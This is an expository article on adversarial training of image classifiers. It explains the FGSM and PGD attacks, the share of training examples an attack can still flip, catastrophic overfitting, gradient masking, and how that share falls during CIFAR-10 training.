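# Attackable data in adversarial training: how many training examples an attack can still flip, and why it matters

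## Adversarial training and the examples an attack can flip

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs can do very badly on photographs that somebody has deliberately altered, even if the change is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the procedure that produces them an attack.

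Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial attacks. During training, an attack alters inputs to make the current model err, and the model trains on these altered inputs with their correct labels. It gradually learns to classify them correctly, so the attack succeeds on fewer of the training images. Most research on this decline uses small image datasets, especially CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and truck.

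### Why small changes fool a classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. When a linear model has many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

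Their argument starts with a linear model, which scores an input $x$ as $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of its values. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the most damaging perturbation moves every input value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score then changes by $\varepsilon m n$. For an image, this change grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only a tiny amount.

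In a made-up example, every weight has size 0.05, and each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by 8/255, which is eight brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The worst-case perturbation shifts the score by about 4.8. Random noise of the same size, which is equally likely to move each value up or down, mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.09. So a model can classify noisy images correctly and still misclassify an image after a perturbation no larger than the noise.

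Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a big change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. A deep network has no single list of weights that gives the directions, so they used the gradient of the loss instead. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training reduces it. Its gradient with respect to the input shows which way to move each pixel to make the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction, and it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

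Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative to the linear account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They attribute vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so a push along one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, they calculated the best attack from these overlaps, and the attacks that gradient methods found closely matched it (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). They present superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability alongside the older explanations, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that it is at least one cause. Counting attackable examples requires a method that reliably finds damaging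 perturbations, but it doesn't require knowing which explanation is right.

### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained a network with equal weight on clean digits and on digits altered by their one-step attack, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that, with large perturbations, a network trained on a one-step attack could overfit to the narrow set of examples the attack produces and have no robustness against a stronger one.

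Their own formulation is the one that the field still uses; Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, and Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, both start from it. For $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

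Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches the permitted range for the version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce those worst-case losses.

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single input value, and the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ caps that change. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which *Robust Alignment* (2026) still treats as the default.

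The limit defines a small box around each training image. Ordinary training needs a decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, that puts each image on its correct side. Adversarial training has to put the whole box on that side, so the boundary may have to bend where a straight line was enough before, which takes a bigger network. When Mądry and his co-authors trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

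Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and pulls the result back inside the box each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(k)}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which for this kind of limit clips any value that has moved too far from where it started. For example, a pixel might have brightness 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient points towards a brighter pixel every time, the first four steps raise the value to 108. The fifth would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Later steps can still change the value, because the gradient may change sign as the other pixels move. If it changes sign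 after the third step, when the value is 106, seven steps downward take it to 92, the lower end of its range. A second clip keeps every value within the valid brightness range, so a pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255.

Mądry and his co-authors tested how well PGD approximates the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and running it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that one run from one starting point does nearly as well as many. They conceded that a much worse perturbation might still exist somewhere that gradients don't lead to. For the outer step, a classical theorem guarantees that training on the exact worst case lowers the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smoother function than these networks compute, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss still fell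 steadily in their experiments.

The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the fraction of examples that the model classifies correctly after an attack. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% after the one-step attack and to 45.8% after PGD with 20 steps, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is also reported.

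### Attackable and guarded examples

Robust accuracy describes a model, but the results of the same test on each image can also be used to sort the data. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms "attackable" for examples close to the decision boundary, which an attack flips easily, and "guarded" for examples far from it, which are hard to flip. The paper treated this as a matter of degree. It estimated an example's distance from the boundary by the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model, and gave closer examples more weight in training.

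Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, turned the distinction into a yes-or-no test, which they needed for a method that mixes attackable examples into new ones. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the version of $x$ that the training attack produces, and write $h_\theta(\tilde{x})$ for the class to which the model then gives its highest score. The example $(x, y)$ is attackable if

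$$h_\theta(\tilde{x}) \neq y,$$

and guarded if the two sides are equal. In words, an example is attackable when the top-scoring class after the attack is the wrong one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments the attack was PGD-10, ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

Whether an example is attackable or guarded depends on the model and the attack. The same image can be attackable in the fifth epoch (one epoch is a full pass through the training data) and guarded in the fiftieth. PGD can miss perturbations that would flip the model's prediction, so "guarded" means only that this attack failed to find one.

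Related terms don't all divide the examples in the same way. Wang and Liu separate failure and success cases of the defence by the same criterion, whether the final prediction is correct after the attack. *Robust Alignment* uses "boundary samples" for a narrower group, the images that the model gets right but that a weaker attack, with a tenth of the usual limit, can already flip.

The attackable share is the fraction of training examples that pass the test:

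$$A(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is a quantity that already had a name. Robust accuracy on the training set is the fraction of training examples for which the two sides agree after the attack, so $A(\theta)$ is one minus that: the attackable share equals the robust training error under the training attack. The identity is pure bookkeeping and holds for any model, provided that both counts use the same attack and the same parameters. It also means that a paper that plots "adversarial training error" is plotting the attackable share, whether or not it uses the word.

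Counting the examples an attack can flip takes almost no extra computation, because adversarial training already attacks every image. Chen and colleagues' algorithm counts them in each small batch right after the attack and before updating the model's parameters, so the total for an epoch combines errors from many slightly different models.

The definition uses only the model's prediction after the attack, not its prediction before. A batch of eight training images illustrates this.

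| Images | Prediction before the attack | Prediction after the attack | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | attackable |
| 2, 3, 4 | right | wrong | attackable |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | right | right | guarded |

The attackable share is 4/8 because it includes the three images the attack flipped and image 1, which the model had wrong from the start. The share is thus the sum of the natural training error (1/8, the mistakes on unaltered images) and the fraction that the attack flipped (3/8).

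*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error, the error rate under worst-case attack, into two parts for classifiers with two classes. The first is natural error, and the second is boundary error, the probability that an input is on the correct side of the decision boundary but within $\varepsilon$ of it. Robust error can never be lower than natural error in this setting, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

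A small exception arises with an actual attack and more than two classes, because the attack can accidentally correct a misclassified example. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45. PGD might change these to 0.35 and 0.33 and spread the rest over other classes. The loss has gone up, but the correct class now has the highest probability. The error under attack is therefore exactly the natural error plus the flipped fraction, minus the fraction accidentally corrected.

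The two parts can behave very differently, and the total doesn't show which one is responsible. The same 2019 paper gives an extreme example in which inputs lie on a line, in alternating stripes of the two classes, each $\varepsilon$ wide. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no natural errors, but an attack can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. On training data like these, the second classifier would have the lower attackable share, even though it is useless.

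For an ordinary network, a fall in the share of training examples that an attack can flip means that the model classifies more of its training images correctly under attack, which is the purpose of the min-max objective. Robust accuracy on new images may not improve, and it can even decline while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving, a pattern that researchers call robust overfitting.

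Chen and colleagues claim that the share of attackable training examples falls during adversarial training, and that this shortage limits robustness. *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* has an abstract that closely resembles theirs, but it says more cautiously that less attackable data "may undermine" robustness.

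## How the count depends on the attack

The attackable share can fall because the model has become harder to fool or because the attack has become worse at fooling it, and the count alone doesn't show which. A different attack gives a different count even on the same model.

Chen and colleagues ran three attacks on one adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Each attack could change each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by up to 8/255. The network classified 51.05% of the images correctly after PGD-20, 49.86% after CW, and 47.25% after AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. AutoAttack caused 380 more errors than PGD-20. The attackable share is measured on training images, but it depends on the attack in the same way.

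### Limit, steps, starts and loss

A larger perturbation limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so for a fixed model, the number of images that some permitted perturbation can flip never falls as the limit grows. Published comparisons usually train a separate model at each limit, so the model changes too. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* trained ResNet-18 at limits from 1/255 to 16/255, and the robust training error, which is the attackable share, rose considerably with each small increase in the limit. At 16/255 the network fit even the unaltered training images poorly, so some of the rise came from images it misclassified without any attack.

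The number of steps matters together with their size. Starting from the unaltered image, three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255, short of the 8/255 limit. With ten such steps, an attack can reach the limit in four and use the other six to search for a better combination of pixel changes. The extra steps may add little while the network is still robust. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a network trained on one-step attacks. Until its robustness collapsed, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the loss from a one-step attack.

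PGD often starts from a random point inside the permitted box. A tester can repeat it from several points and count an image as attackable if any run succeeds, so adding more starts can raise the count but not lower it. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared one start with ten on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and robust accuracy fell only from 43.46% to 43.43%.

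Other models are more sensitive to a thorough search. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compared PGD-20 with PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. Switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered accuracy under attack from 51.96% to 51.28% for standard adversarial training, and from 51.24% to 46.14% for friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack soon after the model errs. The gap between the two methods therefore grew from less than one point to about five. PGD+ uses more steps as well as more starts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starts.

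The last setting is the loss that the attack maximises. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability of the correct class. An attack can raise this loss without changing the predicted class. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, instead lowers the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. The model misclassifies the example when the margin falls below zero.

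Neither CW nor PGD-20 is the stronger attack on every network. CW caused more errors than PGD-20 on Chen and colleagues' standard network, though it also took 30 steps rather than 20. On another of their networks, trained with a one-step attack, CW caused fewer errors, leaving robust accuracy at 45.12%, compared with 43.81% under PGD-20.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The choice of attack matters most when a model trains on a one-step attack. Researchers do this to save time, since a ten-step attack makes training roughly ten times slower. Wong and colleagues moved each image to a random point in the box, took one gradient-sign step and clipped the result. Other papers call this method FastAT. By combining it with general techniques for faster training, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes that reached 45% robust accuracy against PGD.

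They also described a way such training fails, which they named catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, a reasonably robust network can learn to resist the one-step attack very well but lose all its robustness to PGD, with accuracy falling to 0% even on the training images. Whether this happened depended on small details of the attack. With a limit of 8/255, a network trained on full steps from the unaltered image ended with 0.00% accuracy on test images under PGD. A random start raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%.

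Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded both attacks on the CIFAR-10 test set as a network collapsed around epoch 23. Their accuracies convert to these error rates:

| | Errors under the one-step attack | Errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| After the collapse | 13.3% | 100% |

PGD could flip every image that the network still classified correctly, but someone counting attackable examples with the one-step attack would conclude that more than three-quarters of them had become guarded.

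Chen and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained a ResNet-18 with FastAT. The model's PGD-20 accuracy was 43.81% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and 1.44% at the last. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 41.03% to 0.00%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.33% to 89.26%. FastAT includes a random start, but *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that this only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

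Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety in the training attacks. A full step from the unaltered image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly the limit, up or down, so the network may learn to resist only perturbations at the corners of the box of allowed perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but moving every perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. This is strong evidence against the idea.

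They blamed a loss of local linearity. A single gradient-sign step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the box, but it can miss badly if the gradient changes direction. When their network collapsed, the gradient at an image suddenly stopped resembling the gradient at random points nearby. On this account, a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Shortening the step to 7/255 without a random start worked almost as well (45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start, both with early stopping). At a limit of 10/255, training with a random start ended at 0%.

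*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it as it should. If the model classified such an image correctly before the attack, a yes-or-no count would usually include it among the guarded ones.

Loss of linearity describes the change in the network but doesn't explain why further training fails to repair it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation so far. Pan retrained a network on one-step attacks and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack and PGD had similar directions at the first save (cosine similarity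 of 0.82) but unrelated directions at the second (0.00).

Pan compared the collapsed network with a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout this period. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights kept the training loss within 7.5% of its usual level but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss barely changes along this line, training does almost nothing to push the weights back toward the average.

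If that is right, manually resetting the weights to their average should help. Pan tried this on a modified one-step method that, without intervention, collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. Pan reset the weights whenever PGD-10 accuracy dropped more than eight points below its best, and none of four runs collapsed. Four runs are so few that, by Pan's calculation, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain one-step training, because the average weights eventually drift too.

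Other recent work describes the event differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a model responds to a planted trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. These descriptions don't necessarily rule out Pan's weight-drift account, because they concern what the network computes rather than how its weights got there.

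The failure at least takes little compute to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. For the version without a random start, this produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy instead of 0.00%.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Counting attackable examples requires a strong enough attack. After Pan's network collapsed, it had 86% robust accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, although PGD-10 could flip nearly every example. This is called gradient masking. Perturbations that flip the prediction exist within the allowed range, but a short attack doesn't find them by following the gradients near the image, so attackable examples are counted as guarded.

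It can happen because the loss curves so sharply that the first gradient points the wrong way. Pan sketches another way, in which the network increases the correct class's lead in the scores without changing any prediction. With two classes, increasing the lead from 2 to 20 reduces the wrong class's probability from about 0.12 to about two in a billion, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks in proportion. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still use a small one, but the computer may eventually round the gradient to zero, and then the attack has no direction to follow. Pan does not prove that large networks behave this way.

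AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks so that masking is less likely to go unnoticed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy. The other pushes towards particular wrong classes, using a loss that doesn't change when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant, so inflating the scores no longer hides the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients because it only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, as Zhao and colleagues explain. An image passes only if the model classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

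This is how AutoAttack could find the 380 extra errors in the standard network. The gap is much wider for some models trained with more weight on attackable examples. How much each of AutoAttack's component attacks contributes depends on the model. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square found no errors that the two PGD versions had missed.

An image that survives AutoAttack may still be vulnerable. For very small networks, exact calculation can determine whether it is. Wong and colleagues did this for two networks that classify handwritten digits, with changes to the image limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD put the networks' robust accuracy at 97.66% and 97.53%, but the exact figures were 96.7% and 96.8%. So even in these easy cases, PGD counted between 0.7% and 1% of the digits as robust when they were not. The exact calculation takes too long for a network the size of ResNet-18.

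### The step count κ

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish an image that fools the model after one step from one that takes nine. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* records the difference with κ, the fewest PGD steps needed to fool the model. The algorithm starts from the unaltered image with κ at zero. Before each step, it checks the model's prediction and adds one to κ if the prediction is correct. It takes every step regardless of the result.

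With ten steps, κ ranges from 0 to 10. The algorithm checks the unaltered image and the results of the first nine steps, but not the tenth. Five made-up images show the consequences.

| Image | When the model errs | κ | Status after the tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from the start, and throughout | 0 | attackable |
| B | from the fourth step onwards | 4 | attackable |
| C | after the fourth and fifth steps only | 8 | guarded |
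| D | after the tenth step only | 10 | attackable |
| E | never | 10 | guarded |

For image B, the algorithm matches the definition, since the attack needed four steps. The model also misclassified image C after four steps, but it then classified the image correctly again and the algorithm resumed counting, so κ came out at 8. Images D and E have the same κ, although the attack flipped D and not E. Counting every image with κ below 10 as attackable would give a share of 3/5, the same as the test on the final input, but the attackable images would be A, B and C instead of A, B and D.

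Unlike the attackable share, κ ranks images by how hard they are to flip. If an image's κ rises from 2 to 8 but the attack still flips it, the attackable share doesn't change, even though the image has become much harder to flip. For images that survive the whole attack, κ usually doesn't show how close they came to being flipped, because it stops at 10.

The paper treats κ times the step size as an approximate distance to the decision boundary, but this can't be literally true when κ is high. With a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, yet a κ of 10 would imply a distance of 20/255. Later steps rearrange the perturbation within the limit, so κ is better read as a ranking of how difficult examples are to flip under one particular attack. Subsequent papers have proposed margins in the model's output as an alternative.

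### What a comparable figure must state

Two attackable shares are comparable only if the attacks match. A report therefore has to give the perturbation limit, how it measures the size of a change, the number and size of the steps, the starting point, the number of restarts and the loss. It should also specify whether an image counts as attackable when the input at any step fools the model or only when the final input does, because image C counts only under the first rule.

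A report of the count should also specify the model and the images, including whether the count was accumulated over an epoch or computed from one saved checkpoint. It should describe any random crops and flips, since these change the images. Mixed images carry two labels, so they need a separate counting rule. It also helps to report the natural training error separately.

An adequate report might read as follows (the result is invented): "At the end of epoch 30, the model misclassified 45% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after a PGD-10 attack, including those it already got wrong. We used no crops or flips. The attack used one random start, cross-entropy loss, steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each input value, and we tested the model on the attack's final input." If the model was trained on a one-step attack, the report also needs a count from a multi-step attack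 on the same checkpoint. Running AutoAttack on a sample of the images would show how many of them PGD had missed.

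## How the attackable share falls during training

Under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attackable share starts near its maximum and declines slowly. It then drops sharply when the schedule lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's parameters.

The attackable share starts high because an untrained network choosing among ten equally common classes is right about one time in ten, so roughly 90% of the images are attackable before the attack changes any pixels. Starting from a network with ordinary training doesn't lower the share. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used one with 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so essentially 100% of the images were attackable.

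### The curve on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues plotted the attackable share for each epoch of a 60-epoch run, using PGD-10 with a limit of 8/255, but did not list the values. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 at epoch 30 and 0.001 at epoch 45. More and more training images became guarded over the first 30 epochs. After the first learning-rate cut, the attackable share dropped rapidly, while robust accuracy on test images stopped rising and began to fall.

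*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives a similar record using κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands. The paper trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same attack, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60, and computed the mean and median κ of all 50,000 training images after each epoch. The number of guarded images jumped at epoch 30 and then grew steadily.

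The attackable share and κ both changed abruptly at the same point in training. The timing strongly suggests that the lower learning rate caused the drop, but both runs first cut the rate at epoch 30, so the cut's effect is hard to separate from any effect of that stage of training. A cleaner test would compare the attackable share in two runs that differ only in whether the learning rate is cut. The κ paper tried other learning-rate schedules but reported only test errors for them.

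### Why the share falls

Suppose the attack alters a truck image so that the network classifies it as a car. The training update raises the "truck" score on that altered image relative to the other scores. If the increase is large enough, the decision boundary moves past the altered image, so the network classifies it correctly. The next attack on the same truck image succeeds only if it finds a different misclassified version within the box of allowed perturbations. It may well do so, and then the network trains on that version too. The truck image becomes guarded once the attack no longer ends on a misclassified version.

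Cross-entropy loss concentrates this effort on the images that fail. If the network gives the correct class a probability of $p$, the loss pushes that class's score upwards with strength $1-p$. This strength is 0.8 for an altered image with $p = 0.2$, but only 0.05 for one with $p = 0.95$. Guarded images still influence the update, but each one the network classifies confidently contributes little.

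A high learning rate can prevent the network from fitting some images, because an update that fixes one may overshoot and spoil another. For example, two images might both be protected only when the boundary lies between 2.0 and 2.4 on some scale. With steps of 1, the boundary might jump from 1.7 to 2.7 and back, protecting one image at a time, whereas steps of 0.1 can move it from 1.7 to 2.1, where it protects both. A real network has millions of parameters, but overshooting could plausibly explain why a tenfold cut in the learning rate would suddenly let it fit images it had kept missing.

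Measurements of the loss gradient fit this explanation. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tracked the size of the gradient with respect to the input, averaged over attacked test images, as a rough indicator of how sharply the decision boundary bends. This average rose abruptly at both learning-rate cuts. The paper concludes that the network had begun to fine-tune its boundary around the adversarial examples, making it more twisted. Gradient size measures curvature only indirectly, so this evidence is weaker than a direct measurement would be.

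### Updates that move the boundary the wrong way

The truck example follows one image, but each update is based on a whole batch. Xu and colleagues worked out how an update changes the distance $R$ from each correctly classified image to the nearest point on the decision boundary. They define the boundary's speed as the rate at which $R$ changes. When the speed is positive, the boundary is moving away from the image, which makes the image harder to flip.

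Let $\hat{x}$ be the nearest boundary point, and let $\phi$ be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, which is zero at $\hat{x}$. When the limit applies to the largest change in any input value, the speed is

$$s = \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x},\theta)\cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x},\theta)\|_1},$$

where $\theta'(t)$ is the direction and rate at which training changes the parameters. The numerator measures how quickly training raises the correct class's lead at the old boundary point. The denominator measures how steeply that lead changes as the input changes. Suppose an update raises the lead at $\hat{x}$ from 0 to 0.1, and the lead falls by 0.05 for every further 1/255 of perturbation. The boundary then retreats by about 2/255.

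They computed these speeds in two versions of ResNet-18 for a single step of adversarial training on one batch of CIFAR-10 images, using the FAB attack to locate nearby boundary points. The first version was the network with 85% ordinary accuracy and no robustness, and the second had already reached 42% robust accuracy through some adversarial training. Among the correctly classified images with a boundary closer than 8/255, the boundary moved towards 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, so the step made those images easier to flip even though it trained on them.

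A lower learning rate wouldn't fix this conflict, because it changes how fast the boundary moves relative to each image, but not in which direction. The formula describes the very start of an update, before overshooting can occur. The boundary moves towards some images because the batch's combined effect on the parameters is bad for them. The attackable share can still fall if more images leave the group than enter it. These percentages come from one batch and one step per network, so they don't show how often the boundary moves towards the same image over a full run.

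Xu and colleagues then designed a training method, DyART, to reduce the conflict. It directly penalises images for being close to the decision boundary. The penalty is proportional to $e^{-\alpha R}$, where $R$ is the image's distance from the boundary, and is zero beyond a cutoff, so the closest images have the strongest influence. On the network without robustness, the boundary moved towards 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of it, compared with 29.2% under standard adversarial training. In full training runs with a larger network, DyART reached 54.69% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, compared with 53.20% for the standard method. DyART also differs from standard adversarial training in other ways, such as using unaltered images and having no fixed perturbation limit, so reduced conflict may not explain the whole gain.

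### Network size and perturbation limit

How far the share falls depends on the network and on how much the attack may change the images. A ResNet-18 can fit every CIFAR-10 training image with ordinary training, but after adversarial training it still misclassifies many of them under attack. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* trained networks of different sizes for 100 epochs with PGD-10 and a limit of 8/255. Even networks with more than enough parameters for ordinary training hardly reached zero robust training error, and adding many more parameters reduced the error by only a small factor.

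In the same paper's ResNet-18 runs, the robust training error rose with the limit. These runs always used a step size of a quarter of the limit, so the ten-step attack could reach the edge of the box equally quickly in each one. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, standard adversarial training failed altogether at limits above 16/255.

The paper attributes these results to insufficient capacity, meaning that the network can't represent a function that is correct throughout the neighbourhoods of all its training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so doubling the limit multiplies the volume of its neighbourhood by $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. Volume exaggerates the difficulty, though, because a single smooth boundary can put an entire neighbourhood on the correct side without the network learning each point separately.

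Limited training time is another possible cause. The paper says that a network could approach zero robust training error with enough parameters or enough epochs, but its runs stopped after 100 epochs. The networks might have reached a lower attackable share with longer training.

### Which images cross over

A fall in the attackable share shows only the net movement between the attackable and guarded groups. If the share falls from 50% to 48% of 50,000 images, there are 1,000 fewer attackable images. That could mean 1,000 became guarded and none became attackable again, or 3,000 became guarded and 2,000 became attackable again.

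*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the images more finely. It calls an image an outlier if the network misclassifies it before the attack, a boundary example if the network misclassifies only the attacked version, and a robust example if the network gets both versions right. The attackable examples are the outliers and boundary examples, except for the rare outlier that an attack accidentally corrects. An outlier can become a boundary example as training progresses, which leaves the attackable share unchanged. A robust example can also become a boundary example or an outlier when the network improves elsewhere, but the paper doesn't count these changes.

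In one experiment, a small network was trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, robust examples became more common and outliers less common, while boundary examples remained a relatively small group. Much of the fall in the attackable share in this run therefore probably came from the network learning to classify unaltered digits, rather than from a drop in the number of digits that only an attack could flip.

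The distinction matters because the two kinds of attackable example were not equally useful to attack. With seven PGD steps for every digit, the network reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues then left one group at a time unaltered and tried up to seven steps on the others:

| Group left unaltered | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outliers | about 1 point above the 90.6% baseline |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |
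| Boundary examples | no more than 40% |

BulletTrain uses this result to reduce computation. It uses most of its attack steps on likely boundary examples, fewer on likely robust examples and none on outliers. It estimates each image's group from the network's predictions on the unaltered image, which avoids attacking every image just to sort it. Hua and colleagues combined BulletTrain with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. On CIFAR-10, training ran 2.2 times faster, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.35%, compared with 56.61% without BulletTrain.

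Averaged over that CIFAR-10 run, BulletTrain labelled 18% of the training images outliers, 28% boundary examples and 54% robust examples. These labels overstate the attackable share, because BulletTrain limits the robust group to 80% of the network's recent robust accuracy on training batches. Dividing 54% by 0.8 gives an average robust accuracy of about 68%, so roughly a third of the images were attackable. The share under PGD-10 was probably higher, because BulletTrain attacked many images with only two steps.

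### Whether attackable images stay attackable

Attempts to reuse old attacks give some evidence on how the attackable share falls during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved a network at the end of each of three consecutive epochs, attacked each saved copy, and tested the resulting images on the network from the following epoch. The ratios of errors and of losses between the two networks all exceeded 0.93. Adversarial examples transferred less well between networks trained separately with different random seeds.

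An image is still attackable if its old perturbation still fools the network. A new perturbation might work even when the old one fails, so counting only reused perturbations could understate how many images stay attackable. But the ratio compares totals, so an altered image that fools only the later network can offset one that no longer does. The result is good evidence that most attackable images stay attackable from one epoch to the next, but it doesn't give the exact proportion.

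Zheng and colleagues used this persistence to reduce the computation that attacks need. Their method, ATTA, starts each attack from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch instead of from the original image. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of one step each raised the loss as much as a new 12-step attack. Training with one step per epoch took 134 minutes and gave 50.96% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 2,027 minutes and 47.07% for standard PGD-10 training.

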